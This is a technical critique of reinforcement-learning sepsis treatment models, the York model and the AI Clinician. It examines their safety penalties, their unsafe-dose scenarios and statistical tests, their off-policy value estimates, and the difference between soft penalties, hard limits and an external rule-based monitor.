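In the third term, which is new, V is the model's recommended dose minus the dose at the previous step. If the patient was getting no vasopressor and the model recommends level 4, V is 0.786 and the term equals 0.036 × λ₂. For a move from level 1 to level 4, the term is zero.

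Even the largest possible jump therefore exceeds the threshold by very little. With λ₂ set to 1, that jump would add as much to the loss as an error of 0.19 in a Q-value, on a scale from −20 to 20. λ₂ would have to be large for such jumps to affect the loss much. The team tuned such settings by hand on a separate set of validation patients.

### Can the penalty steer training?

The third term, as printed, has a more basic problem. The recommended dose comes from an argmax, which returns the action with the highest Q-value. A network learns by gradient descent, which makes small adjustments to the weights in the direction that reduces the loss. This works only if the loss changes in response to those adjustments.

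Suppose a patient is getting no vasopressor, and the network gives "no vasopressor" a value of 9.0 and "highest dose" a value of 9.4. The program recommends the highest dose, and the penalty is 0.036 × λ₂. If a small adjustment lowers the 9.4 to 9.3, the recommendation doesn't change, so neither does the penalty. The penalty stays constant until that value drops below 9.0, then falls straight to zero. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the switch, where it doesn't exist, so the slope gives gradient descent no direction for adjusting the network.

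Programmers can work around this by replacing the argmax with an average of all the doses, weighted so that actions with higher Q-values count for more. They can also subtract the penalty from the target for the penalized action, so that its Q-value falls during training. Both papers describe the new term as penalizing "the output Q-values", which sounds like the second approach, but the formula doesn't do that. Jia and colleagues made their code public, and an assessor should check how it implements the term before accepting the term as a safety control.

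If the penalty term had no effect on training, the new feature may account for the whole improvement. The papers don't show whether it does, because the team made both changes together and did not report results for either alone. Testing one model with only the feature and another with only the penalty would show which change a hospital is relying on.

The effect of chance is also unclear, because the papers report results for one trained policy of each kind, and networks that start from different random weights can end up with different policies. Raghu and colleagues described their policy as sparing with vasopressors, much like the doctors, yet the York version recommended them 38% of the time after seemingly modest changes to the features and the measure of survival. A fall from 35% to 8% is probably too large to be due to chance, but another training run might give 5% or 12%. Training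 each version ten times would show how much the results vary.

### Safer, but with a lower estimated value

The original model had an estimated value of 10.9, compared with 7.16 for the doctors, an advantage of 3.74. The modified model's advantage was 0.91. By this measure, reducing the sudden dose changes removed about three-quarters of the model's apparent benefit.

Some of the abrupt doses may have helped patients. Or the original model's advantage may not have been real, in which case the team gave up nothing. The estimates are too weak to decide between these explanations. Jia and colleagues fitted a simplified model of how patients respond to treatment and calculated each policy's expected reward within it. For the doctors, they averaged the discounted rewards in the test records. The comparison therefore depends on how accurately the fitted model predicts how patients would have responded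 to doses they never received.

Raghu and colleagues had explained why this is hard to avoid. Their policy picks a single action for each patient state, so weighting the records fails as soon as a doctor picks a different one, and the estimate then depends mostly on the fitted model. They concluded that their value estimates might be unreliable and that they couldn't easily offer statistical guarantees.

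The other common check also failed to show which version was safer. For both versions, mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given doses close to the recommended ones, even though one version recommended large jumps in dose for 756 patients and the other for 170. The more dangerous version, the one with more large jumps, also had the higher estimated value.

### Recorded patients and simulated ones

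The test used patients whom doctors had already treated. In one example, a patient has a mean arterial pressure of 52 mm Hg. The model recommends a vasopressor dose of 0.786, but the doctor gives only fluid, and four hours later the pressure is 72 mm Hg. The model now recommends no vasopressor. Comparing the two recommendations would give a drop of 0.786, but the patient never received that dose. If the doctor had followed the first recommendation, the patient would have been on the vasopressor four hours later, perhaps with a different blood pressure, and nobody knows what the model would have recommended then.

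The model might also make the opposite error and recommend stopping the drug outright when a patient's blood pressure is normal because of a high dose. If doctors rarely gave such high doses, the records would contain few cases that could reveal this error.

The team may instead have compared each recommendation with the dose the doctor actually gave four hours earlier. This is the better test for a program that only advises, because the patient is still receiving the doctor's dose when the new recommendation arrives. The papers describe the measurement as the largest change "in one step" for each patient, which could mean either comparison.

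A simulator could show what happens when the model's own doses follow one another. *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) provides one built from MIMIC-III, with 716 patient states and the same 25 actions. Its files include the average values of 47 patient features for each state. In principle, a tester could give the network these values and the last dose, use the simulator to get the next state from the recommended dose, and repeat.

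The simulator would give only rough results. When doctors seldom used an action in a patient state, it substitutes the average effect of the more common actions, so a reckless dose could appear to have the same effect as ordinary care. Choudhary and colleagues also warn against using the simulator to guide medical practice. It would be good enough for counting how often the model's recommended dose changes suddenly from the previous one, but not for predicting patient outcomes.

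### What the modified model relies on

Jia and colleagues also checked whether the modified model based its recommendations on sensible clinical information. They trained two random forests, which are collections of decision trees that vote on an answer. One predicted whether doctors had given a vasopressor, and the other whether the modified model would recommend one. To measure how important each feature was, they shuffled its values among the patients and checked how much worse the predictions became.

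The SOFA score, which measures organ failure, ranked first in both forests. Mean blood pressure and white blood cell count also ranked high in both, while sex and readmission to intensive care mattered least. The modified model relied less on SOFA than the doctors did and gave more weight to shock index. Shock index is heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure, and it helps to show who needs a vasopressor.

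This is a reasonable way to catch a model that relies on something absurd. But the standard SOFA score goes up when a patient is on vasopressors, so its first place in the ranking may be partly circular. The ranking also doesn't show the direction of each variable's effect, so a model that withheld the drug from the sickest patients could produce the same list. Jia and colleagues caution that the doctors' forest reflects what the database recorded, which may not be what the doctors based their decisions on.

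The check is of little use for assessing sudden dose changes, because both random forests predicted only whether the patient would get a vasopressor and so treated doses of 0.04 and 0.786 as the same. The team did not report a forest for the original model, so it is unclear whether the modifications changed what the network relied on.

### Is 8% close to 3%?

Jia and colleagues judged that the modified model, which had cut the number of affected patients by 77.5%, came close enough to the doctors' practice. But the rates are hard to call close, because the model would still recommend a large jump in dose for about 79 of every 1,000 patients, compared with 26 under the doctors. Allowing for chance in a sample of 2,160 patients, the doctors' rate could be between about 2.0% and 3.3% and the model's between 6.7% and 9.0%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

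Fewer sudden changes wouldn't be enough by itself, because a model can avoid them by withholding the drug. When Fang and colleagues penalized another model for exceeding fixed limits on fluid and vasopressor, it stopped making large changes but recommended almost no vasopressor, with a highest dose of about 0.001. Their own method also eliminated large changes. They describe it as not overly conservative, but its highest dose was 0.11, while doctors had gone above 0.75 in 2.27% of cases. The modified York model doesn't have this problem, since it still recommends vasopressors more often than doctors give them.

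The best argument for accepting 8% is that a doctor makes the final decision. For this to reduce the number of patients with a sudden dose change from the model's 170 to the doctors' 57, doctors would have to reject the change in two out of three of those 170 patients and make no other sudden changes themselves.

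## Defining unsafe doses and counting how often they are chosen

The test of the York model covered one hazard, a sudden change from the previous dose. In 2022 Festor and colleagues tested the AI Clinician itself for doses that are dangerous for the patient at that moment, regardless of the previous dose. They described four such errors and counted how often doctors had made them in the MIMIC-III records and how often the AI Clinician would have made them at the same decision points.

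### The four scenarios

In the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands*, Festor and Komorowski compare choosing obviously dangerous doses to a self-driving car reversing into a wall. A car that never does this can still crash in other ways, but it is safer than one that might.

Each scenario combines a description of the patient with a choice that counts as unsafe. Pressures are in mm Hg. Central venous pressure (CVP) is the pressure in the large veins near the heart, and it roughly indicates how much fluid the circulation holds.

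| Scenario | Patient | Unsafe choice | Decision points with such a patient | Unsafe choices by doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | MAP below 55 | No vasopressor, and no more than 20 mL of fluid per hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B | MAP above 95 | The top vasopressor level, above 0.65 micrograms/kg/min | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | MAP of 55 or less, CVP of 5 or less | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
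| D | MAP of 75 or more, CVP of 15 or more, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | The top fluid level, above 240 mL per hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

Scenarios A and C describe undertreatment. In A, low blood pressure goes almost untreated, which can lead to organ failure and death. In C, the low CVP suggests the patient is short of fluid, so giving none is hard to defend. Scenarios B and D describe overtreatment. In B, the patient's blood pressure is already high. In D, the patient has retained more than 10 litres of fluid and probably needs no more.

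The thresholds are meant to be extreme. *Machine Learning Approaches to Optimise the Management of Patients with Sepsis* (Komorowski, 2019) gives the standard definition of septic shock, in which patients need vasopressors to keep their MAP at 65 mm Hg or more. Scenario A applies only below 55 mm Hg, so leaving a patient untreated at 58 does not count as unsafe. Doctors have no agreed cut-off for low or high blood pressure, so the team repeated its comparison over a range of thresholds. The team also acknowledged that CVP is a poor measure of how much fluid a patient needs, but the records contained nothing better.

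Two clinicians on the team, Anthony Gordon and Matthieu Komorowski, supplied the clinical expertise, and the team refined the scenarios over several rounds. Komorowski had also led development of the AI Clinician. Thresholds from an outside panel would be more credible, especially if the panel set them before anyone had seen how the program behaved.

The University of York's project page mentions five scenarios but doesn't list them or explain why the published paper has four. The team may have dropped or merged one while refining the list, but that is a guess.

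### Was it the same program?

The study covers 984,269 decision points, or about 58 per admission if it used the same 17,083 admissions as in 2018. The original records had about 14 four-hour steps each, covering 56 hours, so the team probably switched to hourly steps.

The dose levels differ too. In 2018, the top vasopressor level started at 0.45 micrograms per kilogram per minute (mcg/kg/min), and the top fluid level at 530 mL in four hours, or about 133 mL per hour. In the 2022 scenarios, the top levels were 0.65 mcg/kg/min and 240 mL per hour. The "original" AI Clinician in this comparison may therefore be a rebuilt version with the original reward, rather than the exact 2018 policy. An assessor should ask which it was, because such policies can change a lot when developers rebuild them from the same data.

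### How often doctors made these choices

Doctors at a Boston teaching hospital left severe low blood pressure almost untreated at more than half of the decision points where scenario A applied. A good share of these cases were probably not neglect. The pressure reading may have been wrong, or the dip may have passed by itself. If the pressure dropped near the end of one time step, doctors may have treated it in the next, making the first step look untreated.

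The high rate matters because the AI Clinician learned from these records, and its filter against rare treatments could not remove a choice doctors made this often.

Scenario A also accounts for about 70% of the doctors' unsafe choices, so any flaw in its definition carries over into the total. Scenario B covers far more decision points, but doctors seldom gave the maximum vasopressor dose to patients with high blood pressure.

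The four counts for doctors add up to 22,489, but Festor and colleagues give a total of 21,489. Overlap between scenarios could explain some of the difference if the team counted each decision only once. The paper describes C as a subset of A, so up to 356 decisions could appear in both, although by the printed thresholds a patient who gets a vasopressor but no fluid can fall under C and not A. A and C can't overlap with B or D, because they require low pressure and the other two don't allow it.

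At least 644 decisions would then have to fall under both B and D, more than a fifth of all the unsafe choices in scenario B. Each would involve a patient with high pressure and more than 10 litres of retained fluid who was getting the top level of both treatments. Such an overlap is possible, but a difference of exactly 1,000 looks more like an addition error or a mistyped digit.

The choice of total barely changes the doctors' overall rate, which is 2.2% of decision points with one total and 2.3% with the other. It affects the comparison with the AI Clinician more.

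### The original AI Clinician against the doctors

The original AI Clinician made significantly fewer unsafe choices than the doctors in scenarios A, B and D, across the range of blood pressure thresholds. In scenario C the difference was not statistically significant.

Some of this follows from what was already known about the program. It recommends less fluid than doctors give, which helps in D but not in C. It also recommends vasopressors more often, so it leaves fewer patients with low blood pressure untreated. The result for B is more informative, because a program that recommends vasopressors nearly twice as often as doctors use them could easily have overdosed more patients whose blood pressure was already high. It chose the top dose for these patients less often than doctors did.

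Overall, the program made 20,079 unsafe choices, 1,410 (6.6%) fewer than the paper's total for doctors. If the doctors' true total is 22,489 and the program's total is correct, the reduction is about 11%.

Either way, the improvement is modest, and the program's rate is still high. At about one decision point in 49, it chose a dose that the team's clinicians had called dangerous. If the study used the same 17,083 admissions as in 2018, the program averaged more than one unsafe recommendation per admission, although a small group of patients probably accounts for many of them. Choosing fewer unsafe doses than the doctors is therefore a weak standard, and the team then retrained the model with penalties for these choices.

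Some of the errors probably come from how the program groups patients, because blood pressure is only one of the 48 variables it uses to do so. A patient with a MAP of 52 can be placed in a group where most people have a normal pressure, and the program will then recommend a treatment that suits the group. The rule tests the patient's actual pressure, which the program ignores after assigning the group.

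The counts also don't measure how often the program would bring patients into these situations. The patients in the records who reached a MAP above 95, or 10 litres of retained fluid, did so under the care of doctors. If the program controlled the doses, more or fewer patients might reach these levels.

### How the statistical test works

To decide whether a difference was larger than chance would produce, the team used a z-test. Take one scenario with N decision points. Let p_AI be the share at which the program made the unsafe choice, p_H the doctors' share, and p the average of the two. Then:

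z = (p_AI − p_H) / √(p(1 − p) × 2/N)

The top of the fraction is the difference between the two rates. The bottom is the size of difference that chance alone would typically produce if the true rates were equal. A z beyond about 1.96 in either direction corresponds to p < 0.05, the usual standard for significance. (The paper's formula for the average contains the doctors' rate twice, which is almost certainly a misprint.)

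Suppose that in scenario D the program made the unsafe choice 36% of the time, compared with the doctors' 37.4%. The average is 0.367 and N is 9,409, so the denominator is 0.0070 and z is −0.014/0.0070, or about −2. A difference of 1.4 percentage points would be just large enough to be statistically significant.

The number of decision points largely determines how small a difference the test can detect:

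| Scenario | Decision points | Smallest significant difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A | 29,089 | 0.8 |
| B | 118,869 | 0.13 |
| C | 661 | 5.4 |
| D | 9,409 | 1.4 |

In scenario B, a difference too small to matter to any doctor would count as statistically significant. In scenario C, the program could be several points better or worse than the doctors without the test detecting it, so the result doesn't show that the two are equally safe.

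### Problems with the test's assumptions

The team judged the program and the doctors on the same decision points, so the data come in pairs, but the formula treats the two rates as coming from separate samples. McNemar's test, the standard method for paired data, uses only the points where one made an unsafe choice and the other didn't.

In an invented example with 1,000 decision points, doctors make the unsafe choice at 374, the program at 340, and both at 320. Only the doctors are therefore unsafe at 54 points, and only the program at 20. The team's formula gives a z of about −1.6, which is not significant. McNemar's test gives (54 − 20)/√74, or about 4, which is strong evidence of a difference. The team's formula understates the evidence for a difference when the program and the doctors tend to err on the same patients, as one would expect from a program that learned from those doctors.

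The other problem, which has the opposite effect, is that the formula assumes every decision point is independent. A patient whose low blood pressure goes untreated for eight hours may supply eight decision points that all reflect one decision. Statisticians correct for this by dividing N by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of points per patient and ρ measures how similar a patient's points are to each other, from 0 to 1. If each patient in scenario D supplied 10 points and ρ were 0.5, the 9,409 points would be equivalent to only about 1,700 independent ones, and the smallest significant difference would rise from 1.4 to 3.2 percentage points.

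The program's choices are even less independent than the doctors', because everyone in the same group gets the same recommendation. The 661 data points in scenario C may come from only a few dozen groups, so changing the recommended dose for one group could change the program's rate of unsafe choices by several percentage points.

Repeating the test at different blood pressure thresholds doesn't solve either problem, although it does show that the team didn't pick a single flattering cut-off. Patients with a MAP below 50 are also counted among those below 55, so significant results at several thresholds come largely from the same data.

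A better approach would be to resample whole patients at random, thousands of times, and recalculate the difference between the program and the doctors each time. This would keep each patient's decision points together and preserve the pairing. The team already used a form of resampling to put confidence bounds on its estimates of policy value. The large differences would probably remain, but borderline ones might not.

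The team made the comparison on the data used for training, a weakness that resampling wouldn't fix. Jia and colleagues had tested the York model on patients it had never seen. Running the four scenarios on the Philips records, which come from other hospitals, would show whether the AI Clinician also has an advantage there.

### Which patients received unsafe doses

The team also looked for patterns in the doctors' unsafe choices. For each scenario, they trained a gradient boosting model to predict from the patient's features whether the doctor would make the unsafe choice. Gradient boosting builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. They then used SHAP to estimate how much each feature contributed to each prediction.

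| Scenario | Features that went with unsafe choices by doctors |
|---|---|
| A | Less organ failure, low lactate, no sedation, little fluid given or retained |
| B | More organ failure, high urine output |
| C | Less organ failure, little fluid retained, low urine output |
| D | More fluid retained, low urine output |

In scenario A, the patients whom doctors left untreated tended to be less ill. Their lactate was low, which suggests that their tissues were getting enough oxygen despite low blood pressure. Festor and colleagues suggest that doctors may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise doing fairly well. If so, many of these choices were reasonable.

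Scenario B looks more like real error. According to the team, very sick patients needed a high dose at first and then stayed on it by mistake after their blood pressure had recovered. In scenario D, doctors gave large amounts of fluid to patients who already had too much and were passing little urine. Doctors often do this when the kidneys are failing, but it can do harm without improving blood flow to the kidneys.

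Some of these associations may result from how unsafe doses were defined. Every unsafe choice in scenario A is to give no vasopressor, and every one in B is to give the top dose. Vasopressor use itself raises the organ failure score, so scores would tend to be lower in A and higher in B even if doctors ignored how ill the patient was. How much this matters depends on whether the score included the dose in question. The lactate and urine findings don't have this problem.

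The analysis covers only the doctors. Analyzing the program's 20,079 unsafe choices in the same way would be more useful to a hospital, because it would show which patients need to be watched most closely when the program gives advice.

### Were some of the choices deliberate?

The strongest objection to the comparison is that doctors sometimes had good reasons for choices classed as unsafe under the rules. If a dying patient is receiving comfort care, doctors do not intend to treat low blood pressure. After a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, arteries can go into spasm, and doctors may raise blood pressure well above normal to keep blood flowing through them. Patients with traumatic brain injury may also need high blood pressure.

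Festor and colleagues reply that they excluded patients whose doctors had limited or withdrawn treatment. The remaining unsafe choices should therefore come mainly from time pressure, a lack of resources, or other factors missing from the records. But they concede that some end-of-life patients will have remained in the data, and that doctors probably made some of the unsafe choices knowingly.

The reply is reasonable for end-of-life care, because the exclusion must have removed many patients receiving it. It doesn't address brain haemorrhage, since those patients were receiving full treatment. The "other factors missing from the records" could include good clinical reasons as easily as bad working conditions.

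This problem biases the comparison in the program's favour. When a doctor deliberately keeps a patient's blood pressure high after a brain haemorrhage, the doctor's dose counts as unsafe. The program has no information about the reason and recommends a lower dose, which counts as safe even though it could have caused a stroke.

By the paper's totals, the overall difference between the program and the doctors would disappear if 1,410 of the doctors' choices counted as unsafe, or about one in 15, were correct decisions that the program would have got wrong. That seems plausible, particularly in scenario A, so the claim that the program is safer than doctors is weaker than it appears from the statistics.

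The objection matters less when the scenarios are used to check the program's safety. A hospital would still want to know when the program recommends no treatment for a MAP of 50, even if a doctor might occasionally have a good reason to do the same.

Later studies can avoid some of these cases by excluding patients at recruitment. Imperial College London's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System* excludes patients who are not for full active care and those whom doctors don't expect to survive more than 24 hours, according to its registry entry. The entry does not list brain haemorrhage as a reason for exclusion, so the scenario B problem would remain.

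### If rules define safety, why use an AI?

If doctors can write down which doses are unsafe, a hospital could program those rules into its existing software and sound an alarm whenever someone broke one. This raises the question of why it would also need a learned model.

The rules cover only the extremes. They apply to at most 158,028 of the 984,269 decision points (16%), a count that assumes none of the patient descriptions overlap. At the other 84%, all 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor are allowed. Where a rule applies, it excludes at most five of the 25, such as the five that include the top vasopressor level, and the doctor still has to choose from the rest.

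No rule applies to a patient with a MAP of 62, a CVP of 9 and three litres of retained fluid. One specialist might give half a litre more fluid, and another might start norepinephrine. Festor, Habli and colleagues (2021) explain in *Levels of Autonomy and Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems* that more rules wouldn't settle the matter because the doctor's aims can conflict. A large volume of fluid may improve the heart's output for now but increase the risk of kidney failure later.

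A program that had learned from thousands of patients might help in this disputed middle range. But the evidence for the AI Clinician is weakest there, since it consists mostly of off-policy estimates, and passing the four rules doesn't strengthen it.

A bad policy could score zero unsafe choices in all four scenarios. Suppose a program recommended a low dose of vasopressor and 100 mL of fluid per hour for every patient at every step. It would never leave low blood pressure untreated, never withhold fluid and never give the top level of either treatment. It would therefore score far better than the doctors or the AI Clinician, while giving vasopressors to thousands of patients who didn't need them.

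The four counts therefore show only that a program avoids certain bad choices, not that it is good. A hospital could get the same protection from the alarm. To justify using the AI Clinician, its developers would have to show in a trial that its advice in the middle range helps patients more than doctors' own judgement does.

The team also did not test whether the unsafe choices led to worse outcomes, because estimating the effect of treatments that another decision-maker chose has the same problems as off-policy evaluation. The label "unsafe" rests on clinical knowledge, which is probably enough for the maximum fluid dose in an overloaded patient, but evidence about outcomes would be more useful for a brief spell of low blood pressure in someone who is otherwise recovering.

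### Hazards outside the four rules

Festor and colleagues list several other hazards that a complete system would have to cover, including rapid fluid infusions for patients with heart failure, fluid in the lungs, or acute respiratory distress syndrome (a severe lung injury in which the air sacs fill with fluid). A failing heart may be unable to pump the extra volume, and injured lungs leak more of it. Scenario D would miss most of these patients because it requires more than 10 litres of retained fluid, and much less can be dangerous for them.

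The team described these hazards as more loosely defined. A rule for heart failure needs a reliable record of who has it and how badly, and a fluid limit for each degree of severity. Without those, the rule would either miss patients in danger or stop doctors from giving fluid to patients with both heart failure and septic shock, who may still need some.

Each of the four rules also applies to a single decision point, so a jump from no vasopressor to 0.6 micrograms per kilogram per minute breaks none of them, even though Jia and colleagues had worked to reduce such sudden changes in the York model. The 2022 paper doesn't test the AI Clinician for sudden changes, and the York team didn't test its model against these four scenarios.

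Unsafe recommendations are harder to detect for rare patients. In *Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition*, Festor, Luise and colleagues (2021) trained a program on a version of the AI Clinician's patient states and had it estimate its own uncertainty. Uncertainty due to limited data was highest in the states that patients seldom entered. Bad advice is most likely in those states, but they contribute so few decision points that even a consistently dangerous recommendation would hardly change the totals. A rule would catch the recommendation only if it were one of the four extremes. Doctors would have to review the recommendations for the rarest states one by one to find the other errors.

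## Retraining with penalties, and how a penalty differs from a hard limit

After counting the unsafe choices, Festor and colleagues retrained the AI Clinician with a reward that subtracted 30 points for each one, on a scale where survival scored +100 and death −100. The retrained model made 18,929 unsafe choices, down from 20,079 for the original. It could still recommend any of them, because a penalty makes the model less likely to choose a dose but doesn't remove that dose from the options.

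### How the team changed the reward

The team kept the original reward at the end of each patient's record and added a 30-point penalty at each step where the doctor had made one of the four unsafe choices, such as leaving very low blood pressure untreated.

They then relearned the policy with Q-learning. Unlike the 2018 method, Q-learning needs no simulator. It goes through the recorded steps one at a time and adjusts the value of the action the doctor took:

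new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

r is the reward at this step, s′ is the patient's next state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action in that state. γ is the discount factor, and α sets how far one record can move the estimate.

Suppose "no treatment" has a value of 50, the best action in the next state is worth 60, α is 0.1 and γ is 1. Without a penalty, the new value is 50 + 0.1 × (60 − 50) = 51. With a penalty of 30, it is 50 + 0.1 × (−30 + 60 − 50) = 48. Over thousands of such updates, the unsafe action settles at a lower value than it would without the penalty.

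It is unclear whether the "original" model in the comparison was also trained with Q-learning. If it was trained with policy iteration, as in 2018, the change of algorithm may explain part of the difference between the two models. Running Q-learning once with the old reward would show whether it does.

The team chose the 30-point penalty by trial and error and described it as necessary and sufficient to change the policy. They chose it using the same records they later used to count the unsafe choices. An assessor would want to see the counts for other penalties, such as 60 and 100 points, and for patients from another hospital.

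### What 30 points can outweigh

Certain survival is worth 200 points more than certain death, so a 30-point penalty equals 15 percentage points of survival, ignoring the discount. The program will still recommend an unsafe dose if it estimates that the dose is better than the best safe one by more than the penalty.

The values in the following table are illustrative and do not come from the study. The unsafe choice is to leave a patient with low blood pressure untreated.

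| Case | Unsafe choice before penalty | Average penalty | Unsafe choice after penalty | Best safe choice | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients in the state meet the rule | 62 | 30 | 32 | 45 | Safe |
| The same, but the unsafe choice looks better | 85 | 30 | 55 | 45 | Unsafe |
| Only 40% of the cases meet the rule | 62 | 12 | 50 | 45 | Unsafe |

The last row results from how the AI Clinician groups patients. Suppose doctors gave no treatment to 100 patients in one group, and only 40 of them had a MAP below 55. Those 40 cases get a penalty of 30 points each and the other 60 get none, so the average penalty is 12 points. The unsafe choice, no treatment, still scores highest, so the program recommends it for everyone in the group, including patients with a MAP of 50.

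A penalty above 42.5 points would reverse that result (17 ÷ 0.4 = 42.5). But the 60 patients with acceptable blood pressure would then get the treatment too.

An unsafe choice can plausibly have a high estimated value. The patients whom doctors left untreated in scenario A tended to be less ill, so many of them probably survived for reasons unrelated to the decision. Their records therefore make "no treatment" look better than it would be for a sicker patient in the same group, and the penalty has to overcome that bias.

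AIhub's *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (2022) raises a more general problem with penalties. Engineers can rarely anticipate when the crucial action on the path to an accident will occur. In sepsis, a patient's MAP may fall to 50 because of a dose chosen hours earlier, when it was 70. Q-learning values the next state by its best action, so if a safe dose is available once the pressure has dropped, none of the penalty is applied to the earlier choice.

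### A small reduction in unsafe choices

| | Doctors | Original AI Clinician | Retrained AI Clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe choices | 21,489 | 20,079 | 18,929 |
| Share of 984,269 decision points | 2.18% | 2.04% | 1.92% |
| Estimated value (median) | 0 | 99.5 | 90 |

The retrained model made 12% fewer unsafe choices than the doctors and about 6% fewer than the original model. Its rate of unsafe choices was lower than the original's in all four scenarios, although the difference was not statistically significant in one of them.

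This result is disappointing because the change was meant to remove these errors. The retrained model still chose an unsafe dose at about one decision point in 52, compared with one in 49 before. Where at least one scenario applied, it made the unsafe choice at least 12% of the time. The difference of 1,150 is a net figure, so the new model may have introduced some errors while removing others. The mixed groups in the illustration are one plausible reason so many errors remained, and unsafe choices with very high estimated values are another.

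The retrained policy recommended low doses of vasopressor more often. Festor and colleagues suggest that the policy was correcting untreated low blood pressure in scenarios A and C. That explanation fits A, where any vasopressor dose makes the choice count as safe, but not C, where the error is withholding fluid and a vasopressor doesn't correct it.

A low dose is also the smallest change that satisfies the rule for A. A patient with a MAP of 45 may need much more, and the count would not show this. An assessor should therefore check whether the doses that replaced the unsafe ones were large enough to treat the patient.

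### Why 99.5 and 90 can't be compared directly

The estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90 after retraining. The team described this as a slight drop and concluded that the usual trade-off between safety and performance was "not really apparent here". But they calculated the two values with different rewards:

| Policy | Survival reward only | Survival reward minus penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 0 | Not given |
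| Original AI Clinician | 99.5 | Not given |
| Retrained AI Clinician | Not given | 90 |

Neither column has a figure for both versions of the program. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the values depend on the reward and that the penalties were bound to lower the retrained version's value. Even if both versions saved the same patients, the retrained one would score lower because of the penalty for each unsafe choice it still made.

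A value of 90 could therefore mean a mortality of 5%, ignoring the discount, if the policy made no unsafe choices. It could also mean that mortality stayed at the 0.25% implied by 99.5, with about one unsafe choice for every three patients.

Penalties can only lower a policy's value, so the retrained policy's estimate on survival alone must be at least 90. The loss in survival is therefore at most 9.5 points, equivalent to a rise in mortality of 4.75 percentage points. If the estimates are sound, this is a fair argument against a catastrophic loss, but even half that rise in mortality would be unacceptable.

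### Why 99.5 is hard to believe

On a scale with a maximum of 100, a value of 99.5 means that about one patient in 400 dies, compared with about one in six in the Philips records.

The average of 99.5 is also hard to reconcile with the discount of 0.99 per step used in 2018. If the team kept that discount, a patient who survived after 14 steps would contribute only about 87 points, and one who survived after 58 hourly steps about 56, so the average could not reach 99.5 even if every patient survived. The team may have used a discount closer to 1, which an assessor should check.

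The doctors' value of 0 is just as odd, because it would mean that roughly as many patients died as survived. In 2018 the doctors scored 56.9 on the Philips records. In *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the AI Clinician's set-up from MIMIC-III, with the same numbers of states and actions and the same reward, and estimated the doctors' value at 64.78. Penalties would lower the doctors' score, but Festor and colleagues say their figure of 0 doesn't include any.

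The penalized value doesn't fit the error counts well either. If the study covered the same 17,083 admissions as in 2018, the retrained model made 1.1 unsafe choices per admission. The penalties would subtract about 33 points, so the estimated value should be no higher than about 67, again ignoring the discount. The estimate may be higher than this because patients would get into danger less often if the program controlled the doses. More likely, the evaluation relied heavily on a few records in which doctors happened to agree with the program and the patient did well.

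The interquartile range for the original policy was 99.5 to 99.5. Resampling the same records can't reveal whether the records with the most weight are unrepresentative, so this narrow range is less reassuring than it looks.

Satija and colleagues also obtained a near-perfect score, 97.68, for a policy trained on survival alone. That policy recommended vasopressors in 562 of the 722 states where doctors most often gave none, and 295 of those recommendations were for large doses. This kind of model and evaluation may therefore often produce near-perfect scores, even for policies that look reckless to a doctor.

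The claim that retraining for safety reduced performance only slightly is therefore unproven. The retrained policy may be as good as the original, but the estimates are too weak to show it. Scoring both policies on survival alone, and counting unsafe choices separately, would at least make the comparison fair.

### What the team ruled out and what it only discouraged

A hard constraint removes an action from the choices altogether. The team instead changed the reward, which the University of York's project page describes most clearly, as "intermediate negative rewards" for each breach of a rule. Two other sources could easily lead readers to conclude that the team had imposed hard constraints. The abstract of the accepted manuscript by Festor and colleagues refers to "safety constraints, intended to limit the action space", and *Rewards and reprimands*, from the University of York, describes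 limiting the program's ability to make dangerous decisions. Both then explain that the team changed the reward.

| Dose | Status in the retrained model |
|---|---|
| Outside the 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor | Impossible by design |
| A combination doctors rarely used for that patient state | Ruled out in 2018; needs confirming for the Q-learning version |
| One of the four unsafe choices | Discouraged by 30 points |
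| A sudden jump from the previous dose | Neither ruled out nor penalized |

Festor and colleagues describe only a penalty in their article, but they give further details of the reward change in a supplement and offer their code on request. An assessor should check both for any action that the team removed outright, and should credit the model with a hard limit only if they find one.

The distinction affects the safety case because, according to *Rewards and reprimands*, Jia had identified the lack of hard-coded rules to prevent obviously dangerous decisions as a hazard. Retraining made those decisions somewhat rarer but added no such rule, so the hazard remains unresolved.

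### Removing doses from the choices

The most direct way to close this gap is to delete unsafe doses from the list before the program looks for the highest Q-value. In the illustration, the program could then never recommend "no treatment" in any state where engineers had deleted it, whether its Q-value was 62, 85 or 99.

Grouping patients still causes a problem when only some of a group meet the rule. If 40 of the 100 cases in a group meet it, engineers have to make one decision for all 100. If they delete "no treatment", the other 60 patients must be given a drug or fluid, and if they keep it, the 40 could go untreated. Splitting the group by blood pressure would help, but each half would have fewer records.

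Removing too much of the training data can make a policy much worse. Satija and colleagues removed every pairing of a state and a treatment that occurred fewer than 100 times. A policy trained on the remaining data had an estimated value of 11.26, compared with 65.95 for the doctors on the same test. When the team kept the rare treatments and gave them a separate negative reward, a policy trained with their own method reached 86.75.

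That experiment removed rare treatments rather than dangerous ones, and it used a strict cut-off. The four scenarios would exclude far fewer treatments. Even for a patient who meets both B and D, 16 of the 25 combinations would remain. A hard limit based on these rules would probably reduce the model's performance only slightly, and a model with that limit would have been a useful third version to test alongside the original and retrained ones.

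### A monitor outside the model

A hospital could also leave the model alone and check its output, in three steps:

1. The model proposes a dose.
2. A separate program, the monitor, compares the dose with the patient's actual measurements and the written rules.
3. If the dose passes, the doctor sees it. If it fails, the monitor withholds it or moves down the model's ranking to the first dose that passes.

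The monitor uses the patient's own blood pressure, so it avoids the grouping problem. It would block "no treatment" for the 40 patients who meet the rule and allow it for the other 60. On the study's records, it would have stopped all 18,929 of the retrained model's unsafe choices, because the team used the same rules to count them.

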